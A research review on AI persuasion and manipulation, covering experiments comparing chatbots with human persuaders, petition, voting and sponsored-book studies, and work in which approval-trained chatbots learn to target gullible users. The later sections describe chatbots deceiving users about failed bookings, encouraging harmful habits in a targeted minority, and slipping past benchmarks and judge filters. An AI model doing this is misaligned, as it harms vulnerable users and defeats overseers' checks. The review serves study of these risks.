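In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. Some of these approaches adapt the argument to the person. But those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on information, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this isn't a randomised comparison of the approaches. Still, there is no sign here that skilled persuaders gain much by adapting to their partner.

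The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that the approaches that change attitudes most are not the ones that change behaviour most, so the AI focused on what a donation achieves in practice.

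Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Since nobody could give more than £1, these extra donors can account for at most 6p of the 15p gap. Most of the gap therefore came from larger gifts, many of them from people who would probably have given something to a canvasser too.

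### Who changed sides

The AI's lead over the human persuaders was fairly even across the population. It was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups. Of the 14 traits the researchers tested, only prior attitude and prior knowledge changed the size of the lead. Prior attitude may matter partly because someone who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can rise by only five points, which leaves the AI little room to outperform a human persuader.

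The AI's lead over human persuaders can be the same in every group even if its effect differs between groups. Suppose the AI moves one group by 20 points and another by 8, while human persuaders move them by 14 and 2. The lead is 6 points in both groups, but the AI's effect is two and a half times as large in the first. The researchers' main statistical model doesn't show whether the AI's effect varied between people, because it estimates a single average effect for each kind of persuader. It allows for some people ending up more favourable than others, but not for some responding more strongly to the AI.

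Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. If opponents respond independently, someone using the AI to persuade five particular opponents would succeed with all five only about 2.5% of the time.

A uniform rise of 14 points would also convert the opponents who started close to the midpoint and leave the rest opposed, so this split doesn't show that half of them were resistant. The 48% isn't a treatment effect either, because some opponents might have crossed the midpoint after a conversation about something else.

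Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, looked for traits associated with susceptibility. They had 770 Italian adults discuss climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with a chatbot once a week for four weeks. After each conversation, people rated how much it had changed their views. A statistical model accounted for about a third of the variation in these ratings (R² = 0.34). People reported more change if they trusted language models, were agreeable or extraverted, or enjoyed effortful thinking.

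The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the ratings aren't treatment effects, and people may misjudge how far their own views have moved. Some predictors came from comments people wrote after the conversations, which a sender would not have in advance.

The finding about effortful thinking also conflicts with the experiments on AI assistants that were consistently wrong, where people who enjoyed such thinking were harder to persuade. Perhaps such people are more open to good arguments and better at spotting bad ones. Whatever the reason, a sender who chose targets by this trait could do well in one setting and badly in the other.

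### Slowing the AI down

An AI can write several paragraphs in the time a debater needs for a sentence. To see how much this mattered, Hackenburg's team held some of the AI persuaders to the debaters' speed and message length. The models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers corrected the target every day:

new target = (debaters' average − p × model's average so far) / (1 − p)

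The share of the sample the researchers had already collected is p. If the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of the sample, its target for the rest would be 45 words.

In the same experiment, the researchers gave elite debaters a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at important moments.

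| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before a message | Effect relative to the unrestricted AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 pp |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 pp |
| Debaters without coaching | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 pp |

The restricted AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters. So at human speed, the AI had no visible advantage over the best-prepared humans in choosing its words or reading its partner.

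The researchers think the advantage comes from the number of checkable claims the AI makes, such as statistics or statements about what a law does. The unrestricted AI made about 37 of these per conversation and the restricted one about 12. The restriction also lowered people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but it lowered their ratings of how well the AI understood them by only about 7 points.

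Across 13 combinations of persuader and experiment, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effects. Each tripling of the number of claims went with a similar gain, so returns diminished. If the pattern held, an AI that already made 37 claims would need over 100 to gain about four more points.

That 89% describes differences between averages. It would be the same even if individuals within each of the 13 combinations responded very differently. The restriction also changed the AI's speed, response length and number of claims together, and people rated the slower AI as more human. So the experiment shows that output matters, but it doesn't establish that the number of claims is the reason.

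### Quantity in place of targeting

More claims might persuade more people because each one adds a little to the case. People may also take a long list of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing every item. A third possibility, and the most relevant to differences between people, is that more claims raise the chance that someone encounters the one they are most receptive to. The researchers mention all three explanations and say that their data can't distinguish between them.

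If the last explanation is right, an AI can persuade people who respond differently without knowing anything about them. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of convincing a particular person. With 12 claims, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. With 37 claims, it is about 85%. A system that knew the person well enough to pick claims with a 20% chance each would need only nine to reach 85%. The first system wastes more claims, but generating them takes little compute.

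This could also explain why personalisation adds so little to conversations full of information, since the AI has already made most of the points that would appeal to the person. Tailoring should then help more when a sender can make only one or two points. The political video ads fit this prediction because they worked better when researchers chose them by party, but GPT-4's short written arguments were no more persuasive when it had nine facts about the reader. To test the idea properly, researchers could fix the number of claims, vary which ones people see, and check whether different claims persuade different people.

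A stream of claims is also hard to check. In the experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with persuasion.

This weakens one part of the argument that variety protects a population, the idea that some people will notice the deception and warn the rest. Few people may notice it in a conversation with dozens of claims. Someone could still check the claims afterwards, but participants had little reason to.

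### Why earlier studies disagreed

Before these experiments, it was unclear whether AI persuaded people better than humans did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was g = 0.02, or 2% of a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. This means that the AI did about as well as the human persuaders, not that it had no effect.

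The results varied a lot around that average. An estimated 76% of the variation between results went beyond chance (the I² statistic). As with the nudges, this is variation between studies, not between people, and the studies used different models, topics, formats and measures of persuasion.

No single feature of the studies explained the variation. Together, the model, topic and format accounted for 82% of it in an analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, which also found that AI did better in conversations than in single messages. However, the analysis fits six numbers to only 12 results, and it ranks the GPT-3 models above the GPT-4 ones. Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may overfit, meaning that it may describe chance patterns in these 12 results that would not hold for new ones.

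The 2026 experiments may explain why the findings differ. Most comparisons in the meta-analysis involved a single written message, and a human who can prepare a message in advance loses little by writing slowly. An AI's speed matters much more in a live conversation. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a static message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. The meta-analysis also covers older models because its search ended in May 2025.

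### Arguing back less

People may also behave differently when they think they are talking to a machine. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments he ran with a colleague, Jung, on questions such as whether it's better to exercise in the morning or evening. The same kind of language model argued against every participant's opinion, but some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to a person.

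People who thought their partner was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. They disagreed openly less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, often because they thought it had no real opinions or only fixed ones. Tomaino proposes that people see little point in arguing with something they can't win over, and that arguing less makes them easier to persuade because they produce fewer reasons for what they already think.

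Further experiments support this account. When the researchers told participants that the AI could change its mind, or asked them to try to persuade it, participants argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. Tomaino writes that the advantage disappeared when participants received a message they couldn't reply to. So a person's belief about AI moderates its influence, and unlike age or personality, that belief can be changed with one sentence of instructions. A service that wants its users to think critically could tell them to argue back.

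The same mechanism may have contributed to the AI's lead over the expert humans. Hackenburg's team didn't tell people whether they were talking to an AI, but a reply of nearly 300 words in under a second strongly suggested it. The restricted AI seemed more human, and people may have argued with it more. If so, some of the 4.2 points it lost came from extra resistance rather than from making fewer claims. Long, fast messages may also leave people less time to think of objections, as the researchers point out.

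Less arguing doesn't guarantee persuasion. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan study in which 482 American adults chose how to handle a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated, and then read an AI's response. Participants became more confident in their choice when the AI agreed with them. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when it disagreed, but they saw the AI as more machine-like and were less interested in using it for such conversations again.

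That study used a single response about a personal matter, whereas the policy conversations ran for several turns and contained many facts. It also measured confidence in a choice people had just made, which may be harder to shift than an opinion about a policy they had seldom considered. Even so, people can dismiss an AI without arguing with it.

### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg's team contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policies rated the same positions five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a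 detectable effect on how much they gave.

Earlier studies had followed people for only a month or two. David Rand, a senior author of two of them, said that about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and about a third in the United States, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). If an effect halved every month, only about 0.1% would be left after ten months. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, which suggests that the loss slows, although the earlier studies used different models and issues.

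An average of 1.9 points could mean that nearly everyone kept a small part of the change, or that one person in seven kept all of it and the rest went back to their old view. The second would be more useful to a sender who wants lasting supporters, and more worrying to anyone concerned about preference shifts.

A sender could try to make up for the loss by talking to people repeatedly. Carrillo and colleagues arranged weekly chats, and people's convictions stayed fairly stable over the four weeks, which offers a little evidence on whether this works. But in the first three rounds of each conversation, the interface encouraged people to look for mistakes in what the chatbot wrote, which an interface designed to persuade people would be unlikely to do.

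### People paid to listen

The participants in the expert-persuader experiments had volunteered for paid online surveys and earned about £12 an hour. People who distrust chatbots or have no patience for politics would be less likely to take part and might respond differently. The four experiments therefore probably understate how much people's responses differ, even though the AI's lead held in nearly every subgroup tested.

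People are also much less likely to pay attention outside a survey. If only 5% of a population sat through such a conversation, an effect of 13.9 points would move the population's average by just 0.7 points. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that making a system persuasive is the easy part, getting someone's attention is difficult, and shifting an opinion they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues, which includes the cost of reaching people, that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods. The saving is real but modest, given how cheaply a model produces text.

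The experiments tested strangers who communicated only in writing. Neither the AI nor the debaters had the trust that people place in a friend or a family doctor, and a skilled speaker may do better in person than in writing. The software also prevented human persuaders from pasting prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. Campaign volunteers who answer voters by text message can normally do both, so the AI's lead over them might be smaller than its lead over the debaters.

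## From opinions to actions, by task and by country

Most of the chatbot experiments measured success by how people rated a policy. The fundraising conversations, in which the AI raised more than the canvassers did, were an exception. A campaign usually also wants people to act, such as by signing a petition, buying something or voting. If the methods that change ratings also produced actions in every country, a sender could use a cheap survey in one country to find the best method for any purpose in another.

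### Agreeing with a petition and signing it

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each person talked with a chatbot for about seven minutes. The chatbot tried to get them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear war, facial recognition or the treatment of mother pigs, except in a control group, where it talked about something neutral, such as recycling. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address and agree to hear from the organisation behind the petition. They also rated their support for the petition on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation.

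The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, people also gave the organisation about 8p more from a bonus of between 50p and £4.

The first experiment compared 15 combinations of AI model and instructions. How much a combination raised support for the petition was almost unrelated to how many signatures it produced (a correlation of 0.05). Support rose more in groups where people said they had learned more from the conversation (0.87), but signing did not (−0.15). These correlations are between groups, so they don't show whether the individuals who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

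The second experiment compared eight strategies. One gave people facts about the issue, which had worked best in the earlier research on opinions. Others asked people to plan when and how they would act, led them through a series of small commitments, or had them imagine regretting doing nothing. The factual strategy was among the best at raising support but the worst at producing signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model choose from all the others produced the largest gain in signatures, 23.7 points.

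The near-zero correlation is imprecise. With only 15 combinations, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55. Each combination also had only about 430 people, so a signing rate could have a standard error of up to 2.4 percentage points. If the true signing rates differed little between combinations, this noise would hide much of any relationship. The factual strategy's last-place finish is better evidence because it came from larger groups and the researchers had planned in advance to test the role of information.

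All eight strategies worked, and their effects on signing differed by only 7.5 points. The researchers suggest that a campaign's main obstacle is getting people to have the conversation, not choosing the right technique.

Other research also suggests that results depend on which outcome is measured. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis of 121 experiments in which AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing what people said they intended to do.

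### Supporters act and opponents reconsider

Changes in support did not match changes in signatures, perhaps because the conversations affected different people in different ways. Support for the petition rose mainly among people who had not strongly favoured it, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The researchers checked that the smaller rise in support among strong supporters was not just because their ratings had little room to increase.

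Similarly, the college reminders helped most with students who were already fairly likely to file. Someone who supports a petition may need only a prompt to sign it, while a sceptic may come to see its merits and still not want to sign.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found the same division among American voters. Before the 2024 presidential election, they randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

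The pro-Trump AI raised Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points out of 100, and the pro-Harris AI raised Harris supporters' likelihood by 2.4. Neither AI significantly changed how likely the other candidate's supporters were to vote. The gains came mostly from people who were not already certain to vote. Among Harris supporters who had not been certain, likelihood ended up 5.2 points higher with the pro-Harris AI than with the pro-Trump one. The difference was half a point among those who had been certain. However, the AIs changed candidate preferences mainly among people who initially supported the other candidate.

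Whether people's prior opinions make them easier or harder to influence therefore depends on the goal. A campaign that used opinion surveys to learn whom it could influence most would contact its opponents, but if it wants signatures or turnout, it should usually contact its supporters.

### Why results differ between countries

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The Doctor Will See You Now reports samples of more than 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. The table shows how much more likely people were to say they would vote for a candidate after talking to that candidate's AI than after talking to the rival's. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard version of the AI.

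| Election | Candidate and effect | Candidate and effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Harris, 3.1 pp | Trump, 2.2 pp |
| Canada | Carney, 8.4 pp | Poilievre, 9.8 pp |
| Poland | Trzaskowski, 9.5 pp | Nawrocki, 6.3 pp |

Each figure combines the effects of two AIs arguing in opposite directions, so the effect of one AI alone would be smaller. In the United States, for example, the share of people who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after they talked with the AI that supported her.

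The American effects may be smaller because voters already knew both candidates well and had firm opinions about them. Comparing the countries can't confirm this, because researchers can't randomly assign people to countries and the experiments differed in other ways. For instance, the American conversations dealt with either policy or personality, while the Canadian and Polish experiments compared several persuasive strategies.

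The value of a strategy also varied between candidates in the same country. Telling the AI to avoid facts and evidence reduced its effect on votes for Poilievre by 6.9 points, to about 3. The same instruction did not significantly change the AI's effect on votes for Carney or for either candidate in Poland.

Google DeepMind's study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, involved 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, who considered questions of public policy, personal finance or health. Results from India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, while American and British results differed in five of 12. Indian participants were more likely to take the actions offered in policy and health, although the experiments strengthened their beliefs less often.

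The researchers conclude that findings about manipulation in one country may not apply in another. But their comparisons combined people who had talked to the AI with people who had only read a set of arguments, so the countries may differ in how readily people act rather than in how much the AI influences them.

The tasks also varied by country. Indians might discuss farm subsidies, Americans the funding of public broadcasters, and Britons tax breaks for private schools. The election experiments are better evidence that the size of the effect varies, because they compare randomly assigned groups within each country.

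### Policy, money and health

In the DeepMind experiments, people first gave their view of a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or said which of two invented food supplements they preferred. About a third then read flip cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one version, and not to deceive people or invent information in the other.

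The researchers counted a belief as flipped when someone who began on the side opposite the intended one crossed the midpoint of a 100-point scale. They counted a belief as strengthened when someone who already leaned the intended way moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. They also offered each person two actions, one of which put some of their bonus money at stake. The percentages below are based on the published counts.

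| Outcome | Flip cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
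| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Beliefs changed more than actions did. In finance, the AI told to manipulate flipped the beliefs of 30 percentage points more people than the cards did, but it raised investment by only 10 points and had no significant effect on requests for an adviser. But people invested their bonus in whatever mix of funds they had finally chosen, so investment measures their confidence in that choice more than their obedience to the AI.

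The researchers describe the AI as least effective in health, which is true relative to the flip cards. The cards did unusually well there, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other customers. But the AI told to manipulate flipped a larger share of people in health than in policy. Health was therefore the hardest of the three areas for someone deciding whether to use a chatbot instead of a leaflet, but not for someone who only cares what people end up choosing. Every group received a message, so the experiments can't show how many people would have changed their minds anyway.

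The model may also have behaved differently on health. People found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there, and the researchers suspect that its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

A smaller trial also shows why the comparison group matters. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. People discussed it with either a neutral assistant or one that secretly promoted a harmful option. Both kinds of assistant used GPT-4o and were given the person's scores on a short personality test.

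There is little sign that the effect of manipulation differed between financial and emotional decisions, although Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible in financial matters. With the manipulative assistant, people switched to a harmful option in about 62% of the financial decisions and 42% of the emotional ones. With the neutral assistant, they did so in either 28% or 36% of the financial decisions (the abstract and the results section disagree) and 13% of the emotional ones. The manipulation therefore added between 27 and 33 percentage points in financial decisions and about 30 in emotional ones.

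### Choosing a book

The largest effects were on a decision that most people would find unimportant, choosing a book. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so an uninfluenced reader would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

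| How people met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book |
| --- | --- |
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Promoted by a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Promoted by the chatbot, with labels and a warning | 55.5% |
| Promoted by a chatbot told to hide its intent | 40.7% |

A chatbot that only listed sponsored books first did little better than a search engine at getting people to choose them. When the researchers told it to persuade, about 60% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with the 20% or so who would have done so otherwise. It therefore won over about half of the remaining 80%, assuming that it never put anyone off a sponsored book. The five AI models in the experiment did not differ significantly.

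Only 22.3% of people in the ordinary persuasion condition reported any bias. The chatbot's success was 5.7 points lower with the "Sponsored" labels and the warning, but that difference could have been due to chance.

People could then keep their book or trade it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% in each condition kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot created real conviction, because people who had faced persuasion valued their choice as much as others did. But most people in every condition took the dollar, so their preference for the book was weak and should be easy to redirect, unlike a preference for a presidential candidate.

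When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions, so roughly one in seven of those who had wanted the book gave it up.

### Tactics and traits

An observer can't judge how dangerous a model is just by counting its manipulative tactics, because they don't work equally well everywhere. The DeepMind researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of responses when they had told the model to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they had not. Yet the model flipped 49% of beliefs with the instruction and 46% without it, and none of the policy results differed significantly between the two versions.

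Part of the reason may be that a total count mixes tactics that were linked to opposite results. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs and behaviour. Conversations that disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information were more likely to change beliefs. The causation could also run the other way, because a model may try fear or guilt when someone is already resisting.

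In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, manipulative assistants that had a hidden goal and a list of established psychological strategies were no more successful than those that had only a hidden goal.

But the instruction to manipulate did matter in some of the DeepMind experiments. In finance, the share of people whose beliefs strengthened was 49% with the instruction and 42% without it. In health, the share who changed sides was 55% with it and 41% without. The researchers had tested their method of detecting tactics only on policy conversations, so they didn't count tactics in finance or health.

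Tactics also seemed to matter in the bookshop. The chatbot was most persuasive when it warned people about the drawbacks of unsponsored books or described those books flatly. When it had to hide its intent, it used these tactics less and persuaded fewer people. It praised the sponsored books lavishly in nearly every conversation, and this praise did not predict success. These associations may not be causal, because the chatbot chose its tactics in response to each customer.

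Personal traits don't offer a simple rule either. Sabour and colleagues found that people with lower self-esteem made more harmful financial choices, while people who felt bound by social obligations made better emotional ones. The evidence is thin because the trial averaged fewer than 120 people per area and the researchers collected well over a dozen characteristics. Even if 15 independent traits had no real effect, there would be a 54% chance that at least one would appear significant.

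### Moving to a new goal or a new population

A system that persuades people in one setting will probably move the average response in the intended direction in another. This held for ratings, signatures, votes and books, with few exceptions. The size of the effect is much harder to predict. Using the Canadian voting results to predict the American ones would have overestimated them by a factor of about three and a half.

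In the petition experiment, a sender who chose a strategy by its effect on opinions would have picked facts and gained 16.2 points in signatures, about two-thirds of what the best strategy achieved. Tuning for the wrong outcome did much less damage here than in the two-choice game, where the adversary trained for the wrong kind of learner kept less than a third of its advantage.

Tuning for signatures and then trying to change opinions could have worse results. The strategies' effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 of a standard deviation, and the strategy with the smallest effect had produced more signatures than the factual strategy.

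A system can avoid much of this loss if it can observe the new outcome. With 1,000 people assigned to each of two strategies, the difference in signing rates would have a standard error of at most 2.2 points, small enough to detect the 7.5-point gap between the best strategy and the worst. A shop or a petition website can run such a test in a few days because it sees every purchase or signature. A political campaign can't see how each person votes, so it has to tune its messages using survey answers.

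## Chatbots trained on approval that learn whom to manipulate

A chatbot company can ask its users to rate every reply, whereas a political campaign seldom learns how anyone voted. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cost almost nothing to collect, and the company can use them to train the chatbot to give replies people like. However, people sometimes like replies that mislead them or encourage them to do something harmful. Training then rewards those replies too, even if nobody at the company wants to manipulate anyone. In the two-choice game, by contrast, the designers picked the adversary's target.

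### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of such training with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers, and gave it four tasks in which a harmful reply could earn a better rating than a good one.

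| Task | What users rated highly | What the chatbot learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talking through a personal problem, as with a therapist | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or drinking | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a flight, hotel, table or event | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advising someone who is unsure about a risky action | Having taken the action and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks |
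| Discussing politics | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

Training ran in rounds until ratings stopped rising. In each round, the chatbot replied to a batch of new users, played by a second language model that also rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers then used a training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make the chatbot more likely to reply as it had in the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and less likely to reply as it had in the worst-rated sixteenth.

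Training on ratings could make the chatbot manipulative without any plan on its part. Its replies vary by chance, so a few are slightly more encouraging. If those replies get better ratings, the chatbot starts the next round more encouraging, and by chance some of its new replies go further still. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on.

### Finding the 2%

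In these first experiments, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour. That is believable for the booking task, because none of the users could see the tool fail, but much less so for the therapy task, where many real people would prefer honest advice to encouragement.

Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy task with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users approved when the chatbot endorsed a harmful wish, while the others approved of responsible advice. The chatbot also received notes describing the gameable users as gullible or overdependent on it and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to advise the rest appropriately. In an example from Carroll's (2024) talk on the study, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a user with a methamphetamine addiction feared losing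 his job if he couldn't stay alert, and the chatbot told him to take a small dose.

The two groups preferred opposite replies, so only a chatbot that told them apart could earn the most approval from both.

The chatbot could learn to identify gameable users from almost any clue. In further experiments, half the users were gameable. In one, the researchers removed the word "gullible", so that the only clue was the user's favourite colour. The chatbot learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target people described as gullible. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to work out which users were gameable during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

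A small target group requires a much better clue, as a short calculation shows. Suppose encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by G and lowers anyone else's by L, and the chatbot's evidence gives a probability q that this user is gameable. Encouragement pays on average when

q × G > (1 − q) × L

If G and L are equal, q must exceed 50%. When half of all users are gameable, a slight hint is enough. When 2% are, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the clue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. The background notes easily met that standard because the researchers had written the trait into them. The 75% and 20% figures imply that the identical-message version offered a far weaker clue. With only 2% of users gameable, a chatbot relying on that weaker clue might have received more approval by treating everyone responsibly.

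### Why ordinary tests miss it

A company that watched only the average rating would have seen it rise throughout training. Spot checks would also be unreliable, because if 2% of users are gameable, a random sample of 50 users has a 36% chance of including none of them.

Standard benchmarks, which use the same fixed questions for every model, did worse than that. Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots on two tests of sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with the user) and one of toxic language. Even chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. The questions didn't include the clues that set off the harmful behaviour, so a larger test of the same kind would not have helped.

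Another language model could usually spot the harm in conversations from the therapy and political tasks, but it often missed the subtler behaviour in the other two tasks. This check also needs conversations like those used in training, which an outside tester may not have. A more direct test would send the same request twice, once with signs of vulnerability and once without, and compare the replies. The researchers made similar comparisons when they had the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. When reasoning about the gameable version of a user, the chatbot nearly always presented the harmful reply as good for that person, though it often also showed a willingness to deceive them.

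### What the remedies did

One attempted remedy mixed examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harm in the therapy task. They did improve the chatbot's benchmark scores, so a company relying on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

The other remedy was to have a language model judge each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. This often reduced harm but didn't eliminate it. In the therapy task, the judge removed most of the obvious cases, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but discouraged people from booking more often. When one user wanted tickets to an international film festival, it said that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring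 and suggested trying a shorter film first. The judge could see that the booking tool had failed, and its instructions described hiding such errors as deception, but it still let many of these replies through.

Carroll compared this to whack-a-mole, since removing one kind of manipulation leaves the incentive to manipulate in place. An audience member asked whether a company could instead identify users whose ratings could be gamed and leave those ratings out of training. Carroll thought the idea was interesting because the chatbot's reasoning could be used to identify the traits that made users gameable.

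### How much rests on the simulation

The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that if some users are gameable and a chatbot can recognise them, ordinary training can teach it to find and exploit them. It can't show how many real people behave this way, because the researchers decided which users were gameable and how they rated replies. They limit their claim in the same way and acknowledge that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who took a harmful action went on to have a good experience.

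The harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result doesn't depend on one model. These models are small by current standards. A larger model might recognise vulnerable users from subtler clues, but it might also retain its safety training better.

An experiment with real people offers some evidence that feedback can teach models to mislead. Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained on human feedback became better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right. However, the evaluators were judging factual and coding questions, and the models had no information about them as individuals to exploit.

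### Making people easier to please

The therapy chatbot exploited wishes that its users already had. A system that deals with the same person for months can also change what they want. Suppose a feed shows someone 100 items a week and they like 60 of them. The system could instead show items that shift their taste towards something it has in plentiful supply. They would like only 50 items in the first week, but 90 in each week after that. Over ten weeks, this would earn 860 likes instead of 600. Rewarding the system only for the current week's likes would discourage this strategy because of the early loss, but rewarding it for the ten-week total would encourage it.

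Carroll and colleagues formalised this in their 2022 study of recommender systems, representing a person's tastes as an arrow u and an item as an arrow x. The person's engagement with the item is the product u·x, which is large when the two arrows point the same way. A recommender trained for the long run maximises the sum of u·x over time. Since u can change in response to what the person is shown, the recommender can raise this sum either by finding better items for the person or by changing the person's tastes, and both kinds of gain count equally.

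Their measure of unwanted shift separates the two:

unwanted shift = Σ E[(u under the recommender)·x − (u under a baseline)·x]

Here x is the item the person chose. The researchers used two baselines, the tastes people started with and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. They then trained a third recommender that also earned reward for how engaging the chosen items would be under each set of tastes.

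| Recommender | Engagement | Scored by starting tastes | Scored by tastes under random items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained for the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for the long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained for the long run with all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-run recommender achieved the highest engagement, but the choices it led people to make would have had no value to them under their original tastes. Adding the two baseline scores nearly eliminated the unwanted shift but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight, though it would matter to a company that sells advertising.

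The simulated users moved towards tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy, so a recommender could change their tastes by controlling what they expected to see. Some tastes also made users choose more predictably, which gave the recommender an incentive to push them towards those tastes. The researchers built in both features to create this incentive. All the users started with similar tastes, so the results don't show which people would be easiest to shift.

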